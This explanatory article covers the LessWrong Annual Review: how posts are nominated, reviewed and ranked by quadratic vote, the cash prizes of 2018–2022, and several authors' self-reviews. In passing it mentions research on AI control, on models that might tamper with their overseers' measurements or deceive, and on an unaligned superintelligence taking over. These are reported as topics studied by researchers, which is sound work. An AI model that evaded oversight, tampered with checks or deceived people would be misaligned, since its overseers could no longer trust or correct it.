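# The LessWrong Annual Review: its cash prizes and its retrospective reviews

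## How the Review works and what a review is

LessWrong is an online forum for long posts about reasoning, decision-making and artificial intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, founded it in 2009, and the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure runs it. Much of the public discussion of AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want) takes place there or on its sister site, the Alignment Forum. Users vote posts and comments up or down, and the votes add up to a score called karma for both posts and users.

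Every winter since 2019, LessWrong users have held the Annual Review, or just the Review, in which they nominate posts from an earlier year, write reviews of them and vote on which ones mattered. The posts are by then one to two years old. Each Review is named for the year its posts were written, so the 2024 Review began in December 2025 and ended in February 2026. For the 2018 to 2022 Reviews, the LessWrong team also paid cash prizes to reviewers and, in most years, to people who wrote top posts.

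### Why the forum looks back

Raymond Arnold, a member of the LessWrong team who posts as Raemon, explained the reasons for the Review in *The LessWrong 2018 Review*, the announcement that started the practice in November 2019. Authors at the time were rewarded with votes, comments and citations, which Arnold thought served some good posts badly. Provocative posts draw many comments, but careful ones often draw few, because they leave less to criticise or because useful criticism takes expertise that few readers have. People tended to forget both kinds once they left the front page, whether or not they had held up. In a comment on *Voting Phase of 2018 LW Review*, a January 2020 post by Arnold's colleague Ben Pace, a team member made the same complaint more bluntly and said that the site runs on people who are a bit bored at work, who upvote what is exciting and comment on what is controversial.

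Arnold also worried about posts whose authors had labelled them as thinking out loud. Some had become the best reference on their subject, but nobody had given their authors a reason to tidy them up. The site's highest honour was curation, where the team features a post. Arnold admitted that the bar for curation was fairly low, because the team would almost never curate anything if it insisted on posts that were rigorous, useful and extremely well written. He wanted a level above curation for posts that had been scrutinised and most likely rewritten. His model was physics, where new ideas go into journals and the important, true ones end up in textbooks.

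The first Review aimed to improve the long-term rewards for authors and to produce a "Best of 2018" book for people who don't follow the site day to day. Arnold also hoped for a clearer public picture of what the community believed about disputed posts. A high karma score could mean that everyone agreed with a post, or only that they found its hypothesis exciting.

Five years later, Arnold's emphasis had changed. In *The 2023 LessWrong Review*, from December 2024, he treated the ranking as an incentive for people to take part. He most wanted the side effect, two months in which long-standing members think in public about how the site's ideas fit together. He also admitted that he wondered every November whether the Review was worth doing.

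### From nomination to final vote

The team has adjusted the rules in most years. The current ones date from that December 2024 announcement, and the 2024 Review kept them.

The Review begins with a two-week preliminary vote, open to users whose accounts were created before the year under review. Users nominate a post by voting for it, and a post with two positive votes moves to the discussion phase. A year earlier, under *The LessWrong 2022 Review*, negative votes also counted towards the two. Arnold's reason for having this stage is the number of posts to consider, which was 1,500 in the first Review and 4,250 in the one for 2021. Users can also import papers and blog posts from elsewhere if they add a short review explaining the relevance. Arnold particularly encouraged this for alignment because so much of the research appears outside the forum.

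The discussion phase lasts four weeks, during which anyone may write reviews. A post needs at least one review to reach the final ballot, which eliminates most nominees. In the 2021 Review, according to *Voting Results for the 2021 Review*, users nominated 452 posts and reviewed only 149 of them. Arnold explained in *The 2021 Review Phase* that, because of a quirk in the software, a late review could still put a post on the ballot after final voting had begun, and that he had decided not to change this. The Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people trying to do the most good with their money and careers, adopted the one-review rule for a retrospective on its own first decade. *Decade review update posts need 1 review to advance*, which announced the rule, explained that people should reconsider a post in today's context rather than let it advance on its original karma. Some LessWrong users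 object that the rule also discourages criticism, since even a hostile review qualifies a post for the ballot.

The final vote lasts two weeks. The ballot makes voters at least skim the reviews of a post before they settle on a vote. A vote of strength 1 means the post was good, 4 that it was quite important, and 9 that it was a crucial piece of intellectual progress. Each voter has 500 points to spend, and strength gets expensive quickly: a 1 costs 1 point, a 4 costs 10 and a 9 costs 45. Behind these prices is a rule from Pace's instructions for the first Review. The first unit of strength costs 1 point, the second 2, the nth n, so a vote of strength n costs

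1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2.

Raising a post from 4 to 9 takes 35 points, enough to give three other posts a 4. The whole budget covers eleven 9s or fifty 4s. Negative votes use as many points as positive ones, and if a voter exceeds the budget, the system scales all of that voter's votes down in proportion.

This is called quadratic voting, after the square in the formula. Pace argued for it in *Quadratic voting for the 2018 Review* (December 2019). If every vote used the same number of points, a voter would do best to put all their points on one favourite, and the organisers would learn little else. Because each extra vote on a post uses more points than the last, the voter has to keep asking whether the next few points would do more good on another post, so the ballot records how much better the voter thinks one post is than another.

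One commenter, who claimed that only a handful of people in the world knew the subject as well, doubted that the voting method holds up against factions that coordinate their votes, but later conceded that the Review was "nearly the ideal use case" because its voters were engaged, very nerdy and not much divided into camps. Another pointed out that extra votes are wasted on a post that is certain to get into the book, so voters who expect others to vote for their favourite will spend their points elsewhere, leaving it underrated. The size of this problem depends on how many people vote strategically, and the commenter expected most to vote in good faith.

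For some years, the team gave triple weight to votes from users with at least 1,000 karma. Arnold disliked the sharp cutoff, and for the 2023 Review he planned a sliding scale with a weight of 1 at 500 karma, 2 at 1,000, 3 at 2,000 and 4 at 4,000. The team publishes the results and treats them as a strong indication of which posts belong in that year's "Best of LessWrong", but keeps some editorial discretion.

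### What people write

Reviewers work from a short list of questions: what the post adds to the conversation, how it affected their thinking and actions, whether its claims are accurate and how they know, whether it contains a smaller claim they could test, and what work should follow. In the 2024 guidance, Arnold mostly asks reviewers for information rather than verdicts. A voter learns more from hearing that the reviewer sent a post to seven people and it helped them understand some particular thing than from hearing that the post is great or overrated.

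Many reviews are reports of use. One LessWrong reader went through two cycles of IVF with their wife and had a start-up mentioned in a post analyse the embryos' genetic data. The reader confirmed that the post's practical advice was generally excellent. *Highlights and Prizes from the 2021 Review Phase*, Arnold's January 2023 selection of reviews he liked, includes the researcher Adam Shimi's review of *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, a post on how AI could bring disaster through the structure of an economy, without any single system seizing power. Shimi had made everyone he mentored on alignment study the post. His review establishes that the post had influence, but his students could absorb a mistaken theory as easily as a sound one. The IVF report is better evidence that a post is right, because the couple tried the advice and saw how it went.

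In an epistemic spot check, the reviewer tests a small part of a post directly by picking a factual claim and looking it up. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, had written a post on the biology of ageing, *Core Pathways of Aging*. It argued against the theory that ageing comes from a build-up of senescent cells, which have stopped dividing but have not died, partly on the grounds that drugs which kill such cells, senolytics, lose their effect soon after the patient stops taking them. According to Arnold's selection, the user DirectedEvolution searched the literature and found a combination of two senolytics that the body clears within hours, yet a single short course eased the effects of leg radiation for at least seven months. DirectedEvolution also found a mouse experiment in which the treatment killed senescent cells in several organs but not in the colon or liver. Surviving cells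 there might repopulate the rest of the body, which would explain a relapse without refuting the theory. These findings weakened one of Wentworth's arguments but did not prove him wrong about ageing, and he replied to the review.

Users also check results by recalculating them. In the 2022 Review, one user re-ran another's statistical analysis of how partners pair up and got a correlation of 0.973 between partners' scores, where the original had 0.857.

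Some reviews critique a post's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo's *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* imagined what AI developers could build with a trillion times more computing power ("OOMs" are orders of magnitude). The blogger Nostalgebraist thought this was an excellent question. Forecasters usually imagine a technology and ask how much computing power it needs, and starting from the computing power instead can reveal alternatives that need less of it or use it better. But Nostalgebraist thought the post's examples described the inputs and left the reader to assume that the results would be impressive. One example was an evolutionary search running for some 50,000 steps. Nostalgebraist calculated that a version with about 1,600 steps was already possible with the computing budget of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and asked what either version would achieve. Arnold wrote that he had not understood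 the post's main point until he read this review.

Critiques can be much shorter. One on LessWrong's page of reviews for 2024 posts responds to a post arguing that a field's median researchers decide which ideas spread in it. The reviewer thought that a minority of researchers probably holds most of that influence, in something like an 80/20 distribution, and voted no.

A self-review is a review by an author of the post, and it can contain any of the kinds of review above. The user 1a3orn graded the predictions in a post of their own about an AI system, which amounts to a spot check. When a user asked under *The 2023 LessWrong Review* what the site wanted from self-reviews, the reply listed these questions: What have you learned since? Have you changed your mind? What would you change about the post (and would you consider changing it)? How have you or others built on it? Authors can often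 answer these better than anyone else, but they also have the most to lose from an unflattering answer.

### Comments, peer review and the Review

A review looks much like any other comment, though some reviews are full posts. Unlike most comments, which are written while a post is new and fade from view with it, a review is written a year or more later, can put the post on the ballot, and is shown to voters as they decide. Since the 2023 Review, any review with at least 10 karma also appears beside the post on the "Best of LessWrong" page, so criticism of a winning post can stay prominent for years.

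LessWrong describes the Review as "kind of like our site's peer review process", though the resemblance is loose. A journal sends a manuscript to a few experts, often anonymous, before publication, and an editor can reject it or demand changes. LessWrong's reviewers volunteer, sign with their usernames, and write about posts that thousands of people may already have read, and nobody can block a post. In his 2019 announcement, Arnold repeated complaints he had heard that journal reviewing is thankless, varies dramatically in quality, and gets political. He wasn't sure whether an open process or a small panel of judges would do better. He was most confident that reviewers should look at older posts, because after a year they can ask whether an idea has become a useful tool. By then, though, a mistaken post has also had a year to spread.

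### What authors were asked to do

From the beginning, authors could withdraw a nominated post, or leave it in and warn that they would have no time to revise it, which put its place in the book at some risk. Arnold asked the other authors to answer their reviewers, say where they disagreed and what follow-up work they would like to see, and ideally update the post where they accepted a criticism. He expected the printed book to help, since people take more care over text that they can't easily edit later. Authors who wanted to keep an old post as a record of what they had believed could add a link to a newer one.

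In 2020, one user objected to rewriting old posts, arguing that they should stay as they were, with at most a line at the top pointing to the new version. A rewrite may lose whatever made readers value the post. It also leaves old comments discussing sentences that are no longer there, and makes an evaluation hard to follow because the post being evaluated has changed.

The reply was that the site keeps earlier versions. After a major revision, a menu at the top of the post gives a separate link to each older text, and an icon marks comments written about an earlier version. The objector found the feature working on a revised post and agreed that it dealt with the immediate worry, but noted that such an arrangement would be harder to preserve if LessWrong shut down. A smaller drawback, acknowledged in the reply, is that the ordinary link leads to the newest version. Someone who follows an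 old citation may land on a text that the person citing it never saw, and has to open the menu to find out what the author originally claimed.

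## What was paid, to whom and by what rule

Reviewing an old post takes hours that most people would rather spend on something new, so the LessWrong team paid for some reviews in the first five Reviews. Counting every budget at its maximum, the prizes came to about $49,000, with roughly $15,400 for reviews and the rest for posts.

| Review | Money for posts | Money for reviews | Rule | Date of award |
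|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $2,000 | Up to $2,000 | Top posts; reviews at $300, $200 or $100 | 2 December 2020 |
| 2019 | $2,000 | Up to $2,000 | Posts mainly by vote; reviews by moderator judgment, favouring fact-checks | 20 December 2021 |
| 2020 | $13,540 | $3,600 | Posts by vote at $1,000 or $500, plus matched user donations; reviews by moderator judgment | 20 February 2022 |
| 2021 | $16,300, of which one author declined $1,000 | $4,875 | Posts by vote and judgment at $800, $600, $400 or $100; reviews by a tariff starting at $50 | Reviews from 23 January 2023; posts 10 February 2023 |
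| 2022 | None announced | Up to $2,900 | Reviews by moderator judgment at $200, $100 or $50 | About December 2023 to 2 February 2024 |
| 2023 and 2024 | None mentioned | None mentioned | | |

The 2021 figure for posts is the sum of the author totals in *Prizes for the 2021 Review*, Arnold's February 2023 announcement. The figure for reviews is the $4,425 he announced that January plus $450 he added in the comments.

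### Late money, then larger sums

The team published the results for 2018 posts in January 2020 and announced the prizes more than ten months later, on the day it opened the next Review. The 2019 winners also had a long wait, from 1 February to 20 December 2021. Arnold apologised to them, explained that the team had got sidetracked, and promised to be quicker. The team had offered the money in advance, so reviewers could know that prizes existed, but those in the first Review had no earlier awards from which to judge how much each kind of review would earn.

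The sums jumped with the 2020 Review. Lightcone put up $10,000 for posts that did well in the vote. Twelve users donated another $1,770, most of it to thank particular authors, and Lightcone matched their donations to make $3,540. Reviewers received $3,600, so their share of the whole was

3,600 / (10,000 + 3,540 + 3,600) ≈ 21%.

In the two earlier Reviews, the budgets for posts and reviews were equal, although the review budget was only an upper limit. Reviewers as a group got more money than before but a smaller share of the total, about 23% in the 2021 Review.

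Payment also sped up. The 2020 prizes came 18 days after the results, and Arnold announced the first 2021 review prizes before the results were out. He explained in *Highlights and Prizes from the 2021 Review Phase* that he wanted people to see how he was awarding them. A reader asked whether new reviews could still win money and was told they could. A year later, Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, gave out more than half of the 2022 prizes about two months before the results.

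The 2022 Review appears to have had no prizes for posts. The results announcement lists prizes only for reviews, and LessWrong's index of Review posts has no prize entry for that year. Moderators picked 31 of the 227 reviews, rating seven "excellent" ($200 each), six "great" ($100 each) and eighteen "good" ($50 each). These prizes add up to $2,900, but the team paid out less because it had already paid two of the winners to write reviews and gave them no prize money.

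Like those two, a user called Bucky was paid outside the prizes. Arnold hired Bucky separately to write in-depth reviews for the 2020 Review. The prize totals therefore understate what the team spent on reviewing, by an amount that is hard to estimate.

### How a post won money

The vote mostly determined which posts won prizes, but the team never awarded them strictly by rank. In 2019 Arnold chose the winners mainly from the top of the vote, but made an exception to award $100 from the review budget to a post he considered a good review of another, highly ranked post. For the 2020 Review, the moderators sorted the results in four ways, one of which gave high-karma users triple weight, and roughly the same posts came out on top each time.

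The team still had to decide what the prizes were for. Several people asked whether the announcement of microCOVID.org, a tool for estimating the risk of catching COVID-19 from everyday activities, belonged in the Review, because it was useful but might not be intellectual progress. Arnold thought it was, because it had taught him to break risk into small units that can be added up, and to separate the risk a person carries from the risk of the activity. If the team printed anything from the project, he would prefer the white paper to the announcement.

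The 2021 awards best show how judgment and votes were combined. Arnold spent a week studying the weighted results. He saw two posts well ahead of the others, then a cluster of six or seven, then a smooth decline with no obvious cutoff. He gave the top two posts $800 each, the next group $600 each, and seventeen more $400 each. He gave $100 each to a last group, whose cutoff he admitted was the most arbitrary.

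He adjusted some prizes based on his own opinion of the posts. He put a dialogue between Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky on the difficulty of alignment in the $600 group, although its vote total didn't cluster with the others there. He found it hard to read but believed it had started some of the field's most important conversations. He gave $100 to Vanessa Kosoy's post on infra-Bayesian physicalism, a mathematical theory of how an agent should reason about a world that contains it, even though the post fell below his cutoff and he said he didn't really understand the theory. He refused to give any money to *Elephant seal 2*, a popular favourite that had come 39th, jokingly citing his "dictatorial power" over the process.

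Prizes went to individual posts, so prolific authors collected several. John Wentworth received $2,800 for ten posts. Wentworth, Daniel Kokotajlo, Duncan Sabien, Yudkowsky and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano together received $8,000 of the $16,300, and 29 other authors shared the rest. Co-authors split the larger prizes, so three people received $200 each from the $600 prize for their report on getting AI systems to reveal what they know. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, turned down $1,000 to avoid a possible conflict of interest.

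Lightcone staff could not win prizes. For the 2019 Review, one of them organised many polls in which users estimated the truth of posts' claims, and Arnold said this work would otherwise have earned a significant prize. In the 2021 Review, one of Arnold's own posts made the $100 group, but he did not receive the money.

The rule did not cover Yudkowsky, who founded the site but was not on the team. After the first awards, a commenter compared letting him compete to letting Taylor Swift enter a song contest on a Taylor Swift fan site. Someone replied that the competition was meant to find the best work, whoever had written it, and that Yudkowsky had not come first.

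Arnold was unsure whether the post prizes were the right size, or did much. He wrote in *Prizes for the 2021 Review* that before FTX collapsed he would have wanted them to be significantly larger, to better reflect the effort and value of the work. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a major donor to AI safety, went bankrupt in November 2022, three months before the awards. But he pointed out that many winning authors had full-time jobs at organisations that gave them time to write. To them a prize was "a nice bonus" on top of a salary, and he didn't know how rewarding they found it. Some new top authors each year had no such job, and he had not worked out how to balance the two groups.

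This doubt applies less to reviewers, since few employers pay anyone to reassess a two-year-old forum post. One reader of the January announcement, a student without a job, said that $100 for a couple of hours' work was "a pretty big deal".

### How a review won money

A member of the team decided the review prizes, without a vote, by reading the reviews and judging what they were worth. The standard changed from year to year.

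In the first Review, the top prize of $300 went to Kosoy for reviews of three posts on alignment and the theory of rational agents. Ngo and another alignment researcher, Rohin Shah, got $50 each for taking part in the discussion, though neither had written a prizewinning review. For the 2019 Review, Arnold paid more per unit of effort for reviews than for posts, because reviewing seemed less glamorous. He made a point of rewarding epistemic spot checks because they took more work than other reviews and too few people were doing them. He could remember only two or three. He did not think they were the most important kind of review, and he recognised that they don't suit much of what LessWrong publishes, since a philosophical argument may contain few facts to look up.

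For the 2020 Review, 22 people shared the $3,600. DirectedEvolution, then posting as AllAmericanBreakfast, received $600, Wentworth $500 and Kosoy $400, while most of the others got $100. The prizes rewarded other useful work besides reassessment. In explaining them, Arnold said he valued criticism, long explorations of an idea, and self-reviews whose authors had learned a lot. He was also grateful for short comments that reminded people that a good post existed and why it mattered.

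For the 2021 Review, Arnold offered $50 for a review that gave at least some detail about why the reviewer liked or disliked a post, and $100 for one that made a good-faith effort to evaluate the post or supplied significant new information. Above that, he used his own judgment of value and effort, and offered $300 to $1,000 for very comprehensive reviews. He invited anyone who was interested but unsure about the payoff to message him and work something out. He hoped every top-scoring post would get a review that dealt with its details and its place in the surrounding debate.

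Nobody had won the larger amounts on the prize scale when Arnold published it. The largest single prize was $200, and he wrote that nobody had produced a particularly in-depth review during that year's review phase. The people with higher totals, led by the user A Ray with $350, had earned them for several reviews. Arnold tried to pay at least $50 to $100 for any review that had taken some effort. Logan Strohl, who writes about careful observation as a way of thinking, was surprised to win $100, having forgotten writing a review. It was a self-review, which Strohl remembered as "closer to a keyboard mash". Arnold replied that he had found it valuable.

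A prize didn't mean that Arnold thought a review was right. Kokotajlo was dismayed to see two critiques of his *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* among the highlights. The one that bothered him more was a long 2021 review by Adam Shimi and two colleagues, for which Arnold was considering a retroactive prize of $400 to $1,000. The reviewers took the post's argument to depend on whether AI developers could get a trillion times more computing power soon. Kokotajlo had presented that increase as a hypothetical and asked how likely it was to be enough for transformative AI.

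Arnold agreed that the reviewers had not described the argument fairly, but he valued their close examination of the post's examples. He said he featured reviews because he had got something out of them, and that he had limited time to check everything in them. The money was mainly meant to reward "intellectual grunt work" that otherwise earned people little. Kokotajlo supported paying the reviewers. Their exchange still shows a weakness in the payment scheme. It rewards visible effort more reliably than accuracy, and judging accuracy would have required someone to check the reviews themselves.

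The 2022 awards kept the $50 and $100 prize levels but were more selective, going to about one review in seven. They also favoured self-reviews, which authors write about their own work. In Habryka's first round, self-reviews won ten of the nineteen prizes, including three of the four worth $200, and earned $1,050 of the $1,750 awarded (60%).

### Recognition instead of cash

The Review has always offered authors rewards besides money. The team turned the first three Reviews into printed books: *A Map That Reflects the Territory*, which went on pre-order in December 2020, *The Engines of Cognition* a year later, and *The Carving of Reality* in August 2023. The 2021 Review had no book. Instead, in February 2024, the team gave the top 50 posts of each year their own artwork and a place in a new section of the site. One reader liked the designs but worried that people would read posts because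 of how they looked. LessWrong has also experimented with prediction markets in which users bet on which posts will do well in a future Review, so that promising posts get attention before their Review begins.

Arnold wrote in *The 2023 LessWrong Review* that the biggest problem with earlier Reviews was the weak incentive to write thoughtful reviews, which tended to vanish from view soon after publication. The team had "patched this by manually paying out prizes", but he wanted a system that encouraged good reviews more naturally. His solution was to display well-rated reviews beside winning posts on the "Best of LessWrong" page and in the featured items at the top of the homepage. The homepage hides these items during the Review to make room for voting tools.

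Reviewers now earn the reward through upvotes from other users, rather than by impressing one member of the team as they did under the tariff. Arnold advised reviewers to put their most important point in the first sentence, because readers see only that sentence unless they expand the review.

The top post of the 2023 Review was about AI control, the attempt to keep AI systems safe even if they try to get around their safeguards. In the comments on *Are we full of bullshit?*, the December 2025 announcement of the 2024 Review, someone replying to sceptical users pointed out that Wentworth's case against this research was displayed alongside the post. Wentworth won no money for it in the 2023 Review, but anyone browsing the winners could find the objection.

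The team also praises reviewers by name in its results posts. In *Voting Results for the 2023 Review*, Arnold thanked Wentworth and two other alignment researchers, Ryan Greenblatt and Steven Byrnes, and showed the top of the reviewer leaderboard. Exactly 100 people had written reviews. The next year 94 people did, and the team again published part of the leaderboard and particularly thanked Kosoy. It also gave a friendly mention to Zack Davis, whose reviews had drawn the most disagreement.

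Neither results post mentions cash, and the posts that opened those two Reviews offered none, so the last prizes on record are those of February 2024. But the team has never announced an end to the prizes, and it has changed the rules often. The Review of 2025 posts is due to begin in December 2026. As of 5 December there was no sign of an announcement, so it is too early to say whether the prizes have ended permanently.

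## Authors who reviewed their own posts

A self-review can easily end up just promoting the post again. For it to count as reassessment, the author has to name a specific claim, compare it with evidence that appeared after the post, and say what changes, whether that is the claim, the author's confidence in it or the author's work. An author who concludes that a claim still holds has also reassessed it, as long as the evidence could have contradicted it.

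Many self-reviews take the easier course of restating a post, adding context or making small repairs. These can all help readers, but they don't test the post's main claims. In the 2020 Review, one author called a post the best they had written in years and endorsed it "word-for-word", and another reported coming across more examples since writing theirs. In the 2019 Review, an author added a calculation as a footnote.

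Judging a post in hindsight can also be unfair. *2020 Review*, the user Vaniver's December 2021 announcement of that year's discussion phase, advised people looking back at early writing on COVID-19 to think less about what they would have written had they known more than about how well they had reasoned under uncertainty. Luck affects whether a forecast comes true, so an author who admits a miss is not necessarily admitting to bad reasoning.

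One self-review from that year was a simple check of eight claims. Its author and a co-author had made them early in the pandemic, when they disputed statements by the US Centers for Disease Control (CDC). Five described things that had already happened, and no new information had overturned them. The two had been right about masks. The CDC had been right about packages, although it was guessing. The last claim was too ambiguous for anyone to ever know who was right.

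### Three graded predictions

The user 1a3orn did much the same for a post about AI. *EfficientZero: How It Works* explained a system that had learned to play Atari video games from about two hours of play per game, roughly what a person would need. Researchers call this ability to learn from little experience sample efficiency. The post ended with three predictions, which 1a3orn graded a little over a year later. *Highlights and Prizes from the 2021 Review Phase* reproduces the grades.

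The first was that other systems would quickly overtake EfficientZero in sample efficiency. 1a3orn marked this wrong because EfficientZero still held the record on Atari. The verdict was strict, since the prediction had allowed between 3 and 24 months and that time wasn't up. But 1a3orn had also expected a gain of at least 25% near the start of the period, and none had come.

The second prediction was that researchers would turn to systems that handle many kinds of task, or at least test their systems on many benchmarks. 1a3orn marked this correct but said it hadn't been a hard prediction. One example was DreamerV3, a Google DeepMind system that had the second-highest mean score on the Atari test, after EfficientZero, did well on five other benchmarks and obtained a diamond in Minecraft. The other was Gato, a single DeepMind model trained on a wide range of tasks. 1a3orn conceded that two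 systems were only a sample and that good evidence would require a thorough literature survey.

The third prediction was that reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, could still improve a lot without any insight that overturned the field. No result in a single year could have refuted this prediction. 1a3orn thought the evidence supported it but called the judgment "inevitably subjective".

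In the self-review, 1a3orn named claims and checked them well, but said less about what changes as a result. 1a3orn took back the first forecast but did not ask why progress had been slower than expected, or whether to expect slower progress in future.

### Two projects in interpretability

Two interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside a neural network when it produces an answer, won prizes in the 2022 Review for reassessing their own methods. They reached nearly opposite conclusions about the field.

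Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, won $200 for his review of a post on causal scrubbing, a method he had developed with colleagues for testing explanations of a neural network's behaviour. A researcher first writes down which parts of the network matter for the behaviour and what each part computes. A program then replaces the numbers flowing through the network with numbers from other inputs, wherever the explanation implies that the swap should make no difference, and makes all the swaps at once. If the network still performs as well as before, the explanation gets a high score.

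Shlegeris still thought the method's score was by far the most reasonable measure of how much of a behaviour an explanation accounts for, and he doubted that anything simpler could have produced one number for a whole explanation. But he gave up on the research the method was meant to support. Redwood had used it to examine induction heads, components that continue a repeated pattern, so that a network which has read "Harry Potter" once will predict "Potter" the next time it reads "Harry". These were less simple than the circuit many people had described. The method also gave mediocre results for an explanation of how GPT-2 small, an early language model, picks the right name to finish a sentence like "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to". Redwood abandoned interpretability a few months later, and Shlegeris was glad it did and wished it had never started.

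This is clearly a reassessment, and few self-reviews report a bigger change of plan. But low scores show only that particular explanations were poor, while Shlegeris concluded that nobody would be able to explain larger networks faithfully, partly because he believed nobody ever had. He also thought that few people had adopted causal scrubbing partly because it makes their explanations look bad, and that the explanations really were bad. A critic could answer that the test may be too strict if nearly every explanation fails it.

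A commenter pointed out uses that Shlegeris had left out. Explanations of small networks trained to do modular arithmetic had held up quite well under the test, and two researchers had used similar tests to confirm their solutions to a set of interpretability puzzles. Shlegeris agreed that the number of uses wasn't zero. He advised people who work with the insides of models to judge a technique by whether it helps with a practical task, such as catching a model that tampers with the measurements people use to check on it.

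Lee Sharkey, who won $100, was far more hopeful. His post, Conjecture's *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* (2022), came from the AI safety company where he then worked. Networks seem to represent more concepts, or features, than they have neurons, by spreading each feature over many neurons and using each neuron for many features. This is called superposition, and it makes single neurons hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that tries to undo the mixing. It learns a large dictionary of features and rebuilds the first network's activity from as few of them as it can. Its training minimises

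(reconstruction error)² + λ × (sum of the sizes of the coefficients),

where a coefficient is the amount of a feature used and λ sets how heavily to penalise using features at all. On artificial data whose true features the researchers knew, this simple method recovered them.

In his self-review, Sharkey expected the method to stay central to the field for the foreseeable future, citing two teams, one under his supervision and one at the AI company Anthropic, that had since used it or a close variant on language models. One mistake he listed was dividing the penalty by the number of features in the dictionary, which he did to keep the penalty per feature steady as dictionaries grew. But if the number of true features is fixed, a bigger dictionary needs a stronger penalty to keep spare entries unused, and the division made good settings harder to find. A colleague spotted the problem during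 the follow-up work. Sharkey also found his original results on a language model underwhelming, and strongly suspected that he hadn't trained those autoencoders for long enough.

Sharkey's clearest regret was including an estimate of how many features a model contained. The post had offered weak, tentative evidence that a model with an internal state 256 numbers wide contained more than 100,000 features, or about 400 per number. If that ratio held for the largest models, extracting their features might cost more than training them. Sharkey had hedged the estimate heavily, but he had the impression that many people still read too much into it.

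The penalty itself also has a flaw, which Sharkey described and a reader then worked out in miniature. Suppose an autoencoder with a single feature has to reproduce the number 2, and λ is 1. For a positive guess x, the loss is

(2 − x)² + x.

Its slope is 2x − 3, so the best value is x = 3/2. The autoencoder could output the exact answer, but a lower value scores better because larger coefficients incur a larger penalty. The reader had believed that this kind of penalty was exactly what the task needed, and credited the self-review with changing their mind. Sharkey also listed other open problems, including that the features are probably too fine-grained and that the method doesn't show how they interact.

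All of these points are specific and most rest on later experiments, but his estimate of the post's impact does not. He thought the post had brought this line of research forward by between 0.1 and 4 months, a fortyfold range. He also argued that the uptake partly vindicated Conjecture's then policy of publishing quick, scrappy results. The uptake does count in the policy's favour, but the over-read estimate of 100,000 features was one of those results.

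### A forecast and a survey

*Why I think strong general AI is coming soon* (2022), by the user porby, gave a median date of about 2030, so porby had to reassess the prediction years before that date. porby wrote the post for a competition run by the Future Fund, a grantmaker, and noted in it that financial incentives apparently work.

On the part of the argument about hardware, porby changed position twice. In a May 2023 revision, porby said the post's largest miss was probably the revenue forecasts for Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, because they had not allowed for American restrictions on chip exports. Nvidia then published results showing that revenue had already recovered and was heading for a record. By the time of the self-review, which won $200 that December, the forecast looked too low. The post had considered what would follow if Nvidia's production grew another fivefold in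 three years. Nvidia's quarterly data-centre revenue had just grown 3.4-fold in two quarters, from $4.28 billion to $14.51 billion, and porby now called the fivefold figure conservative.

Later results support this. Nvidia's data centre revenue was $62.3 billion in the quarter it reported in February 2026, nearly fifteen times the figure for early 2023 (SiliconANGLE, 2026). As porby acknowledged, revenue is an imperfect measure of the number of chips shipped because prices change too. The chip boom supports one premise of the post but doesn't settle whether the chips will produce general AI by 2030.

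In the May revision, porby also revisited the larger claims. The expected dates had hardly changed, because GPT-4 was near the middle of what porby had expected. Readers can't check that, since porby described the expectation as a vague gut feeling. porby's estimate of the danger had fallen to about 30 to 35%, partly because of encouraging news from interpretability research.

Victoria Krakovna, an alignment researcher at DeepMind who posts as Vika, revisited her 2022 post *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*. In it, eight members of her team gave their views on 43 arguments by Eliezer Yudkowsky for expecting advanced AI to end in disaster. They largely agreed that an unaligned superintelligence could easily take over. They mostly rejected his claim that survival requires a "pivotal act", a drastic step that stops everyone else from building dangerous AI, at least if it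 meant a small group acting alone. The post identified seven questions underlying the disagreements.

Her self-review, which won $50, revisited four of the seven. She had become somewhat more optimistic that countries and companies could cooperate, given a year of progress on AI governance. Researchers had begun to design tests of dangerous capabilities, but she didn't yet know how well these measured what they were supposed to. Language models seemed to show surprisingly little tendency to pursue goals by whatever means worked. Their ability to deceive seemed to lag a bit behind their usefulness for alignment research, though she warned that this could change.

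Krakovna chose the right things to check, because these questions could change her colleagues' answers, but her evidence is brief. On deception, she gave examples of models being useful, such as writing evaluations and critiques, but none that measured how well they deceive, so she supported only one side of the comparison. She acknowledged that she had not rerun the survey, and expected the answers to be much the same or to have shifted somewhat towards disagreeing with Yudkowsky.

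She identified a fault in the survey's design. Her colleagues had often agreed with an argument as worded but not with what it implied about the risk, and a single rating hid the difference. She hoped someone would run a version with two separate ratings.

### A framework its author found obvious

The pseudonymous writer janus won $100 for a self-review of *Simulators*, a September 2022 post about what kind of thing a language model is. *Janus' Simulators*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains that earlier writers on AI risk had sorted future systems into agents that pursue goals, genies that follow orders and oracles that answer questions. janus argued that models like GPT fit none of these categories and are more like a set of physical laws for text. Given an opening, the model generates what comes next, and the characters in that text, such as a helpful chatbot, may have goals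 that the model itself lacks.

In their review of *Simulators*, janus wrote that the post said mostly obvious and uncontroversial things, and that people who found it controversial had mostly misunderstood it. Although janus would now write it differently and considered some of its distinctions arbitrary and premature, they endorsed everything they could remember writing. They listed many pieces of further work, such as finding where the analogy with physics fails. They also wrote that if *Simulators* ended up as their most significant contribution, they would have failed abysmally.

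janus's review is candid and helps explain what the post was for, but it doesn't compare any of the post's claims with anything learned since. janus considered the claims obvious, and so had little reason to reassess them.

Another reviewer concluded that the core thesis was wrong. Some text is much harder to predict than to write. Suppose a web page shows a hash, a scrambled code computed from a message, followed by the message. The writer started with the message, computed the hash and put it first. A model reading from left to right sees the hash first and has to work backwards to the message, and simulating the writer doesn't help. The reviewer expected a capable model to solve many prediction problems directly, without simulating whoever produced the text.

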